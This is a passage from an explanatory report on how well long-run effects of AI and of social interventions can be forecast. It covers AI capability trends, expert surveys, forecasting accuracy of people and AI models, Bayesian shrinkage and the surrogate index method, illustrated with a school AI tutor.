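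Skill at short-range forecasting may still help at long range. Nearly all the tournament's participants were capable forecasters, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and there were only 38 questions. A better test will come in 2030, when the next set of questions resolves and the institute can check whether accuracy over five to eight years is correlated with particular views about the long run. For now, the data do not support treating a forecaster's recent successes as a reason to believe their forecast for 2100.

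### The pace of change as a source of error

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half the time. Horizons have doubled at roughly regular intervals. In December 2025, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, which Sarma and colleagues note was above even that trend. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

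On a trend like this, a small error in the doubling time soon becomes a large error in the forecast. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. A forecaster who assumed a doubling time of six months would predict fourfold and sixteenfold growth, so the two-year forecast would be too low by a factor of four.

Experts who follow AI closely have had trouble keeping up with its progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, alongside superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at a stricter standard of 80% success would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, before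 the survey closed, METR had already measured one model's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

When progress is this fast, a forecast can also be right about an event but badly wrong about its timing. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports the panel's answers from August and September 2025, covers the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) puts the median expert's forecast at 60% by 2040. That forecast gets a decent Brier score of 0.16 if the event happens at any time before the deadline. But if the chance is steady from year to year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 6% for the first year. A forecaster who expected a steady chance would therefore get the same score whether the solution came in the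 first year or the last, although a solution in the first year would have been much more surprising.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. They mean, roughly, a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

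Eleven days after that revision, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The main disagreement is over how far performance on tidy test problems carries over to ordinary work, which anyone forecasting the effect of a deployment also has to judge.

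The measurements behind the trend come from few sources. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited a sample of public evidence on AI progress and found that 73% of the quantitative results came from one METR programme. An independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time barely changes under different treatments of the human completion times, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. That speed may not carry over to other fields, including those where results are harder to check, such as whether a tutor has encouraged a discouraged child.

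### Jobs, growth and other effects on society

Many people have predicted that AI will destroy jobs, but few of their predictions have been graded. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed, and hospitals were still hiring and training radiologists in 2021. Hinton had inferred what would happen to a profession directly from what he expected AI to be able to do. Even if the software had arrived on time, reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and hospitals might have responded to cheaper readings by ordering more scans. This one miss is weak evidence about job forecasts in general, though, and the website deliberately picks the loudest predictions and had settled only five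 by September 2026.

The careful forecasts about AI are too recent to grade. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%, half a percentage point above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically project for the medium run.

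The researchers also asked for forecasts assuming that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and a fall in labour-force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, from 62% to 55%. Respondents attributed about half of the fall, equivalent to around 10 million jobs, to AI.

Karger and colleagues split the experts' disagreement into two parts, one about how fast AI will advance and the other about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The second part was larger, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Published models differ just as widely. One study they cite projects that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and another projects 0.5 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, the first estimate would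 raise productivity by less than 1% and the second by up to 14%. Economists also still disagree about how AI has affected employment so far, so forecasters don't share a starting point.

In mid-2026 the expert panel gave forecasts for worlds with slow and with rapid AI progress up to 2030. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

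| Outcome | Recent value | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |

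The gaps between the last two columns resemble impact forecasts, but a world with rapid AI progress would probably also differ in other ways, such as how much its governments and companies invest. The experts don't expect every outcome to improve with AI. They predict average life satisfaction worldwide, 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, will be only about 5.5 to 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI advances.

Median forecasts also leave out a wide range of uncertainty. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, but gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Across the panel's earlier questions, Karger, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Averaging the experts' answers would deal only with the disagreement.

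The panel's views are also changing. In 2025 and again nine months later, its members rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than the experts in the 2022 tournament, raised their average rating more. However, 74% of respondents stayed within one point of their first answer.

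### How wording changes long-run answers

Small changes in a question can shift forecasts about the distant future by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

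The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the others for the chance by certain fixed years. On the question about tasks, respondents given the first format put the 50% point 17 years away, and those given the second put it 34 years away. The formats were assigned at random, so the gap reflects the wording rather than a difference between the people.

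The combined answer is also unstable over time. The forecast date for all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The new date may well be more accurate, since ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. But anyone who had based a twenty-year plan on the 2022 date would have had to revise it a year later.

Readers can misunderstand a long-run forecast even when the respondents answered sensibly. Aigazine, a news site, reported that the expert panel gave 23% odds of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an online forum post, points out that the panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. A panellist who gave rapid progress no chance, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered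 23%. The panel's organisers had made the same mistake in their report and later corrected it.

The pupils using the school district's AI tutor turn thirty-two in 2047, the year by which researchers give an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. If that happens, what a pupil learned in seventh-grade mathematics may have little to do with what they earn. But when the question is about occupations instead of tasks, researchers put the even chance 69 years later, in 2116. An analyst who predicts a 2% gain in the pupils' earnings has to make an assumption about which answer is closer to the truth.

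## How well people and AI models predict what an intervention will cause

Randomised trials make it possible to grade impact forecasts because the randomly chosen control group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the treatment. Researchers can collect predictions of the treatment's effect before anyone has seen the results, then compare them with the measured difference between the groups.

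The trial's answer is itself only an estimate. Suppose 1,000 pupils get the AI tutor and 1,000 do not. The luck of who landed in which group gives the measured effect on test scores a standard error, or typical chance deviation from the true effect, of about 0.045 SD. A forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would still seem to miss by about that much. If f is the forecast, τ the true effect and SE the standard error, then on average

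(f − measured effect)² = (f − τ)² + SE²

so a fair grade subtracts SE² from the squared error.

Forecasts about a new ten-year trial would take ten years to score, like any other ten-year forecasts. On Manifund, Bernard proposed instead asking forecasters about trials that began years ago and will soon report long-run results. Forecasters can know only the early results, typically from two years after the start. Predicting the effect at year ten is then much like making an eight-year forecast, but it can be scored within months.

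The shortcut probably makes the task somewhat easier than real forecasting, because forecasters who don't know what happened to the people in the trial can still know about any recession or epidemic that struck the country in those eight years. A school board choosing a tutor in 2027 can't know which recessions or epidemics will happen by 2047.

### Forecasts by people

Bernard carried out the plan with Philipp Schoenegger, collecting 25,980 forecasts from 511 people on seven trials that had measured effects over at least five years. Academics and experienced forecasters were more accurate than members of the public on every measure. Experienced forecasters beat academics on the logarithmic score, at least partly because they were better calibrated. But Bernard reported on Manifund that all three groups were overconfident.

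Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. Averaging many people's answers improved accuracy. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, details of the intervention or information about the local setting, but found no evidence that any of these made predictions more accurate. The comparison between academics and experienced forecasters rests on a small sample, because Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 forecasters he wanted. He spent $1,100 on them, which covers 22 hours of work at $50 an hour.

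Accuracy can also vary greatly between outcomes of the same programme, as Casey, Glennerster and colleagues found in *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023). Their trial covered 236 poor rural communities in Sierra Leone. From 2005, a programme called GoBifo gave a randomly chosen half of them about $5,000 each for projects such as latrines and community centres, and six months of help with including women and young men in decisions. The researchers collected new data in 2016. Before analysing it, they asked 126 experts to predict the programme's effects on infrastructure and the local economy, and on institutions, including trust and collective action.

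| Outcome | Forecasters | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on infrastructure and economy | All experts | 0.218 SD | 0.204 SD |
| Effect on infrastructure and economy | The researchers themselves | 0.147 SD | 0.204 SD |
| Effect on institutions | Policymakers in Sierra Leone | about 0.25 SD | 0.066 SD |
| Effect on institutions | The researchers themselves | 0.008 SD | 0.066 SD |
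| Share of control communities entering a grants competition | All experts | 36% | 98% |

The average forecast for infrastructure was almost exactly right, although individual answers ranged from zero to 0.5 SD. On institutions, local policymakers expected nearly four times the effect that the trial found. Unfamiliar units may explain some of this overestimate, since Casey and colleagues note that these policymakers were less likely to have statistical training. Academics tended to underestimate the effect on institutions, and 11 of the 23 faculty members predicted exactly zero, which lies outside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Experts who saw the programme's earlier results made better predictions about institutions, but not clearly better ones about infrastructure.

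The grants competition illustrates the difference between state and impact forecasts. Every expert underestimated how many control communities would enter, and their average forecast was 62 percentage points too low. The experts expected GoBifo to raise entry by 7 points, and it made no visible difference, so their impact forecast was off by only about 7 points. This smaller error was partly luck, because 98% of communities entered without the programme, which left almost no room for an increase.

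*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) gives a better idea of people's typical errors because it covers a much larger collection of forecasts. It analyses all 100 projects posted over four years on a website where researchers invite predictions of their results. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than non-academics, while expertise in the field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, so a board that relied on its most confident adviser would tend to get a less accurate forecast.

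Many decisions require only a choice between two policies, but individual experts are not very good at that either. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis used 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials and found that only 65% of individual experts picked the better of two policies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Groups are more reliable. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts that went into it.

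### Forecasts by AI models

AI models can now predict treatment effects clearly better than simple baselines. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models economists' registered plans for studies, nearly all of which were randomised, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and the results came out after their knowledge cutoffs. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

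The table covers 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026, the only ones new enough to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The skill score compares each error with the error from always predicting zero.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.41 |
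| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.25 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.13 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0 |

Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD from predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its root mean squared error was about 0.15 SD, nearly three times the median, because its predictions for a few papers were very far off. Part of the error came from noise in the studies. On the questions with a known standard error, subtracting that noise lowered Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015.

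The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. Vivalt asked the models for ranges that would contain the reported effect 80% of the time. Five of the six models gave ranges that contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1's did so only 65% of the time. The models' errors tended to be larger when their ranges were wider, whereas among people, greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy.

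The models may have already seen some of the answers. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared early in talks, abstracts or news reports, and the models still beat the average-effect baseline when up to half of the papers they had forecast best were removed. Some registered plans also contained results from pilot studies. Two papers with such plans, on nursing-home admissions and on Brazilian voters' use of news, supplied 594 of the 862 questions, but Vivalt limits their influence by giving each paper equal weight. Without the papers that had pilot results, Astra's error is 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero.

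The selection of questions is harder to correct for. The models drafted 14,103 questions from the registered plans, and about nine-tenths were dropped, mostly because the papers reported no single matching result. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and these may be the easiest to forecast. Astra's lead is smaller against a stronger baseline. For this baseline, Vivalt took an older collection of development studies and predicted each study's result by pooling the others on the same intervention and outcome. The baseline's error is 0.035, after an adjustment for the different effect sizes in the two samples. Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

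The study didn't collect human forecasts on the same questions, so it can't show whether AI models predict treatment effects better than experts do. Comparisons between AI and human forecasters in 2026 mostly concern state forecasts, which predict future events rather than the effects of actions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of state forecasts. That result and Vivalt's make it reasonable to consult AI models about a planned trial, especially when the alternative is one confident expert.

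### From a trial to a whole society

Most of this evidence covers short periods, though Vivalt does not break the errors down by time horizon. Some of the recent papers are survey experiments, which usually measure an effect within minutes of the treatment. Others include a three-month trial of AI assistance in drafting patents and a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, an AI tutor. The Khanmigo experiment, which supplied two questions, is the closest to the school district's purchase.

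If a forecast of the district tutor's effect on earnings missed by Astra's median error of 0.053 SD, it would be off by about $2,100 a year, more than the $1,200 gain the seller claims. Forecasts might be more accurate for earnings than for other outcomes, because schooling products rarely change adult earnings much, but then always predicting zero would be more accurate too.

A deployment across a whole society also changes things that stay fixed in a trial, so a forecaster could predict every school trial correctly and still be wrong about the national rollout. When a few hundred pupils get an AI tutor, universities keep their entry standards and employers keep their pay scales. If every pupil in the country gets one, good mathematics marks become common and may be worth less to each pupil. Teachers may also retrain or leave.

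AI models may also predict trials well because the trials resemble earlier ones. Economists have studied reminders, cash grants and tutoring many times, and a model can draw on that literature. Vivalt asks what such predictable studies add to research, and whether economists should attempt more ambitious projects. Few past studies resemble the worldwide spread of general-purpose AI, so a good record on ordinary trials is weak evidence that models can predict its effects.

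The researchers who ran the trials had also already chosen which outcomes to measure, such as test scores or patent quality, so the models only had to predict the results. Anyone estimating the impact of a deployment has to identify the outcomes first. If pupils with an AI tutor gradually stop asking each other for help, an analyst who never thought of that will leave it out, however accurate the rest of the estimate is.

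Trial forecasts are still of some use for large deployments. A forecast of how the tutor affects test scores in ten schools is a sensible starting point for estimating its effect in ten thousand. The additional steps add error, but there is a standard method for allowing for it.

### Shrinking an estimate as its noise grows

The method is to combine the estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow normal distributions, the best combination is an average in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance. That average can be written as

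posterior = prior + weight × (estimate − prior)

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

Suppose the effects of school products on later earnings average zero, with a standard deviation of $2,000 a year, and the seller estimates a gain of $1,200 a year. If the noise in that estimate also has a standard deviation of $2,000, the weight on the estimate is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 (with variances in millions of squared dollars), and the board should expect a gain of $600. If the noise has a standard deviation of $6,000, the weight is 4/(4 + 36) = 0.1, and the expected gain falls to $120.

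Shrinking estimates can therefore change which of two options ranks higher. Suppose a tutor's makers promise a gain of $1,200 on weak evidence, while a well-tested reading programme has an estimated gain of $800. If the tutor's estimate gets a weight of 0.1 and the programme's gets 0.5, their expected gains are $120 and $400, so the programme ranks higher.

In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard estimated how fast the noise in forecasts grows with the horizon, using eight trials in developing countries that lasted between five and twenty years. The forecasts came from a statistical method that extrapolates from early results, not from people's judgement. Because long-range questions may be easier or harder than short-range ones, Bernard compared forecasts of the same effect made different numbers of years ahead. For example, a deworming programme's effect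 on income at year ten can be predicted from two years of data or from six. The noise grew gradually and roughly linearly with the horizon.

If the line continued, estimates would shrink slowly. An estimate would keep 10% of its value after 561 years according to the summary published by Rethink Priorities, or after 1,600 years according to the introduction to the same piece. Both figures extrapolate centuries beyond a twenty-year record, and Bernard warns that allowing for a curved line produces a very wide range of answers. The difference is much smaller over the tutor's horizon. If noise started at zero and grew in a straight line, an estimate would keep about three-quarters of its value after twenty years using the first figure and about nine-tenths using the second.

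That is encouraging for anyone who has run a trial and measured its early effects. The seller of a new tutor has not done so, and a national rollout adds noise that no trial in the sample contained. The formula also assumes that overestimates and underestimates balance out, but people's forecasts of treatment effects tend to be too high. Bernard removed the average error from the statistical forecasts before measuring their noise. An analyst can do the same only with enough graded forecasts of a similar kind, and none exist for society-wide AI deployments.

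### Whether unforeseeable effects cancel out

The tutor will affect more than earnings at thirty-two. It will change which universities some pupils attend and whom they meet there, and so which children are born. Those children's actions will have effects for centuries. Nobody can foresee these effects, and together they may be far larger than the ones anyone can predict. Philosophers disagree about whether this should affect decisions.

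James Lenman argued in 2000 that our inability to foresee most consequences is a serious problem for any theory that judges actions by their total consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Hitler. The total consequences of his mercy may have been terrible, but no one could have known. If most actions have such far-reaching, unforeseeable consequences, we can foresee only a tiny fraction of what counts under the theory, and we are clueless about which actions are best.

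A common reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. On this view, the bandit's mercy was as likely to lead to a great benefactor as to a tyrant, so only the life he saved should count in judging it. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating the two outcomes as equally likely. He added that, even if it did, the foreseeable benefit would be a very weak reason compared with everything else at stake.

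Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts the reply for some cases but not others. When someone helps a stranger across the road, there is no more reason to expect distant harm than distant benefit, so the possibilities balance. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and does not think it should trouble us. Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out bed nets to prevent malaria saves children's lives, but it may also change population growth, with further effects that could be good or bad. AI tutoring for a whole country looks more like the bed nets, because better mathematics might speed up both medical research and the development of weapons.

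Others have argued that the distant effects of most actions fade, so the foreseeable effects outweigh them. This is plausible for many small choices, but less so for an action that changes which institutions survive or whether humanity does. Longtermists, who think that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future, point to such actions.

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Christian Tarsney tests the case for longtermism with two models in which predictable influence becomes harder to achieve further into the future. The case looks strong if one is willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, but otherwise it may depend on disputed facts about the world. In a talk, *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney also says that accurate, non-trivial predictions on a scale of more than a century are very hard to find, and that researchers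 have barely studied the question.

The shrinkage formula can represent the disagreement between Greaves and those who expect effects to cancel out. A prior of zero amounts to assuming that unknown benefits and harms balance. Suppose instead that reasonable people disagree about the prior, with some putting it at −$400 and others at +$400. When the seller's estimate has a weight of 0.5, the pessimists expect a gain of $400 and the optimists a gain of $800, so both would call the tutor beneficial. At a weight of 0.1, the pessimists expect a loss of $240 and the optimists a gain of $480. The estimate is then too noisy to settle whether the tutor does good or harm, so each side's answer depends on its prior.

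## Estimating long-run effects from early measurements

A school board that distrusts forecasts of the AI tutor's effect on earnings can instead run a year-long trial, measure the tutor's effect on test scores, and use the records of earlier pupils to estimate what such a change in scores is worth in adult pay. The best-known way of doing this is the surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from several early measurements, called surrogates. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and the conditions under which it gives the right answer.

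### How the method works

The analyst needs two sets of data. One comes from the new trial and shows who got the tutor and how they scored a year later, but not what they will earn as adults. The other contains old records of childhood scores and adult earnings for people outside the trial. Neither set includes both tutor status and earnings, so the analyst has to use the scores to link the tutor to earnings.

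1. In the old records, fit a model that predicts earnings at thirty-two from test scores at thirteen and from background characteristics such as parents' income.
2. Use that model to predict the earnings of every pupil in the new trial, with and without the tutor. Each pupil's prediction is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for pupils without the tutor from the average for pupils with it.

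In symbols, let S be the early measurements, X the background characteristics and Y the long-run outcome. The index is the average outcome in the old records among people with the same S and X,

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

and the estimated effect is

(mean of μ(S, X) with the tutor) − (mean of μ(S, X) without it).

When the model is a straight line, the calculation is just multiplication. Suppose the trial finds that the tutor raises scores by 0.2 SD, and in the old records each additional 0.1 SD is associated with 1% higher earnings. The estimated effect is then 2%, or $1,200 a year on earnings of $60,000, which is the gain the seller predicts.

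The model can also combine several measurements into one estimate, so the board doesn't have to guess which matters more. For example, the tutor might raise scores while pupils miss one more day of school a year. If the old records link each missed day to 0.3% lower earnings among pupils with equal scores, the estimate falls to 1.7%.

### The three assumptions

The answer is correct on average if three assumptions hold. In the table, W shows whether a pupil got the tutor, and P shows whether a person belongs to the trial or to the old records. Y(1) and Y(0) are a pupil's earnings with and without the tutor, and S(1) and S(0) are the matching scores. ⊥ means "is independent of", so knowing one thing gives no information about the other.

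| Assumption | In symbols | Meaning for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Fair assignment (unconfoundedness) | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the trial | Among pupils with the same background, those who got the tutor were no different at the start from those who did not |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the trial | Among pupils with the same scores and background, those who had the tutor go on to earn the same as those who did not |
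| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | Pupils with the same scores and background earn the same in the trial as in the old records |

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Surrogacy, which the statistician Prentice formulated in 1989, is much harder to satisfy. It fails if the tutor affects earnings in some way that the scores don't capture, or if something unmeasured, such as motivation, affects both scores and earnings. Motivated pupils tend to score higher and earn more, so the link between scores and earnings in the old records partly reflects motivation. Predictions based on that link will overstate the effect on earnings of a tutor that raises scores but not motivation.

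Comparability also requires overlap, meaning that the old records must include people with the same combinations of scores and background as the pupils in the trial. Otherwise the model has to extrapolate to kinds of pupils missing from the records.

Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in this setting, so the two datasets can't show whether they are true. They also show that if there is no limit on how far surrogacy can fail, and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. To get a useful range, the analyst has to limit how far surrogacy can fail. If the board believes that effects not captured by the scores could raise or lower earnings by at most 3%, an estimate of 2% means a true effect between about −1% and 5%. The limit has to come from outside the data, and with this estimate the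 board can be sure that the tutor does any good only if the limit is below about 2%.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the tutor also weakens pupils' study habits, because pupils stop struggling with hard problems on their own, and this lowers their adult earnings by 3%. Test scores at thirteen don't reflect the loss. The true effect on earnings is 2% − 3% = −1%, but the index still gives +2%, and a larger trial would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

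Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves an early measurement, and people with better early measurements do better in the long run, yet the treatment makes the long-run outcome worse.

The paradox has caused deaths in medicine. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had been shown to suppress. Although the drugs improved the surrogate, irregular beats, they more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

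Regulators still rely on surrogates when the outcome is slow or hard to measure. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. It received accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials had conflicting results on whether it helped patients.

The paradox can occur even when the treatment works only through the surrogate. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe how this could happen on a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. If a change led 80 loyal subscribers to watch five more hours a month and 20 wavering ones to watch one hour less, average viewing would rise by 3.8 hours. But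 the loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, and some of the wavering ones would now cancel, so the service would lose subscribers despite the increase in viewing.

The usual remedy is to measure more things. Athey and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets people to click on an advertisement without making them want the product. An analyst who counts only clicks will overrate it, but will overrate it less by also recording how long people stay on the seller's website. Similarly, a trial of the tutor could record how long pupils keep trying at a problem they can't solve. But the index can include only measurements that the old records also contain, and few schools twenty years ago recorded how long their pupils persisted.

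### Tests against long trials

Researchers can test the method on trials that have already run for many years. They hide the long-run results, estimate them from the early ones, and compare the estimate with what happened.

Athey and colleagues estimated long-run effects from early measurements for GAIN, a 1980s programme that helped Californians on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people took part and 1,040 served as a control group. Over nine years the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, the researchers built an index from the records of 13,725 people at three other Californian sites. The table shows the estimates in percentage points. The "effect so far" is the estimate an observer would get by assuming that the average effect up to that point would continue.

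| Data used | Effect so far | Surrogate index | Nine-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The programme pushed people into jobs quickly and its effect then faded, so the effect measured over the first 18 months was nearly twice the true long-run effect. The index came close because the old records showed how much an early job usually matters for employment years later. Its 18-month estimate of the effect on earnings was also close, at $239 a quarter against a true $249.

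This test was easier than it looks. The nine-year average includes the first 18 months, and gains in those months make up about 30% of the total effect. The people in the old records also lived in the same state and looked for work in the same years as the people in Riverside, so comparability is much more plausible than it would be with records from twenty years earlier. Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library showing which early measurements have matched long-run results for each type of programme. They don't claim that 18 months is enough for other programmes.

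Bernard and colleagues ran a broader test on nine trials in developing countries, with outcomes measured five to twenty years after the start. The programmes included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy. On average, the index underestimated the long-run effect by about 0.05 SD, roughly half of the true average of 0.105 SD. The typical error, counting both overestimates and underestimates, was about 0.10 SD, almost as large as the average effect.

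Bernard and colleagues suggest two causes. The early surveys probably missed some of the ways the programmes helped people, and the prediction models pulled everyone towards the average, which shrank the gap between the treated and untreated groups. They say analysts can reasonably treat such estimates as a lower bound, but this depends on the missing effects being mostly good, as they seem to have been in these trials. In the tutor example, the missing effect is harmful, so the index is too high. Bibaut and colleagues also expect overestimates on streaming services, because free time increases both viewing and loyalty.

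The standard errors of the index estimates were on average 52% as large as those from the trials' own long-run data. The prediction leaves out much of the luck that makes people's incomes differ, so it varies less than income does. The smaller standard errors make the estimates look more trustworthy than they are, because standard errors don't include the error from a false assumption.

Bernard and colleagues found no relationship between how well a model predicts outcomes and how well it estimates a treatment's effect. In the old data, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, and the bias in the estimated effects was about the same at high and low correlations. Parents' income, for example, may predict a child's earnings very well, but it doesn't help estimate the tutor's effect, because the tutor doesn't change it.

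The results are inconclusive on whether errors grow with the horizon. The typical size of the bias rose by 0.006 to 0.009 SD for each extra year between the last early measurement and the outcome, but the increase could be due to chance. If it is real, it would add 0.12 SD or more over twenty years. In an earlier paper on one of the nine trials, a cash-transfer programme for schoolchildren in Colombia, Bernard found that the method worked well over five years but poorly over ten, for which fewer suitable early measurements were available.

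The nine-trial study probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. Its main analysis used each trial's own control group as the old data, so the old and new data were comparable almost by design. Researchers also tend to follow up a programme for a decade only if its early effects were large and looked likely to last, and those effects are the easiest to extrapolate. The method may also be less accurate for complicated programmes. The typical bias was 0.107 SD for programmes with several parts or a different treatment for each person, and 0.059 SD for simple ones such as deworming pills. An AI tutor that adapts to each pupil would belong in the first group. With only 16 treatments to compare, though, the difference could be due to chance.

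### What online platforms have learned

Internet companies have far more experience with this problem than schools or governments do. The largest run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Most experiments last two weeks or less, but the companies want to know what users will do months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop.

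Most of the experts thought it was rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. Netflix researchers looked at 200 experiments and found that the decision they would have made after two weeks matched the one they would have made after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft staff wrote in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

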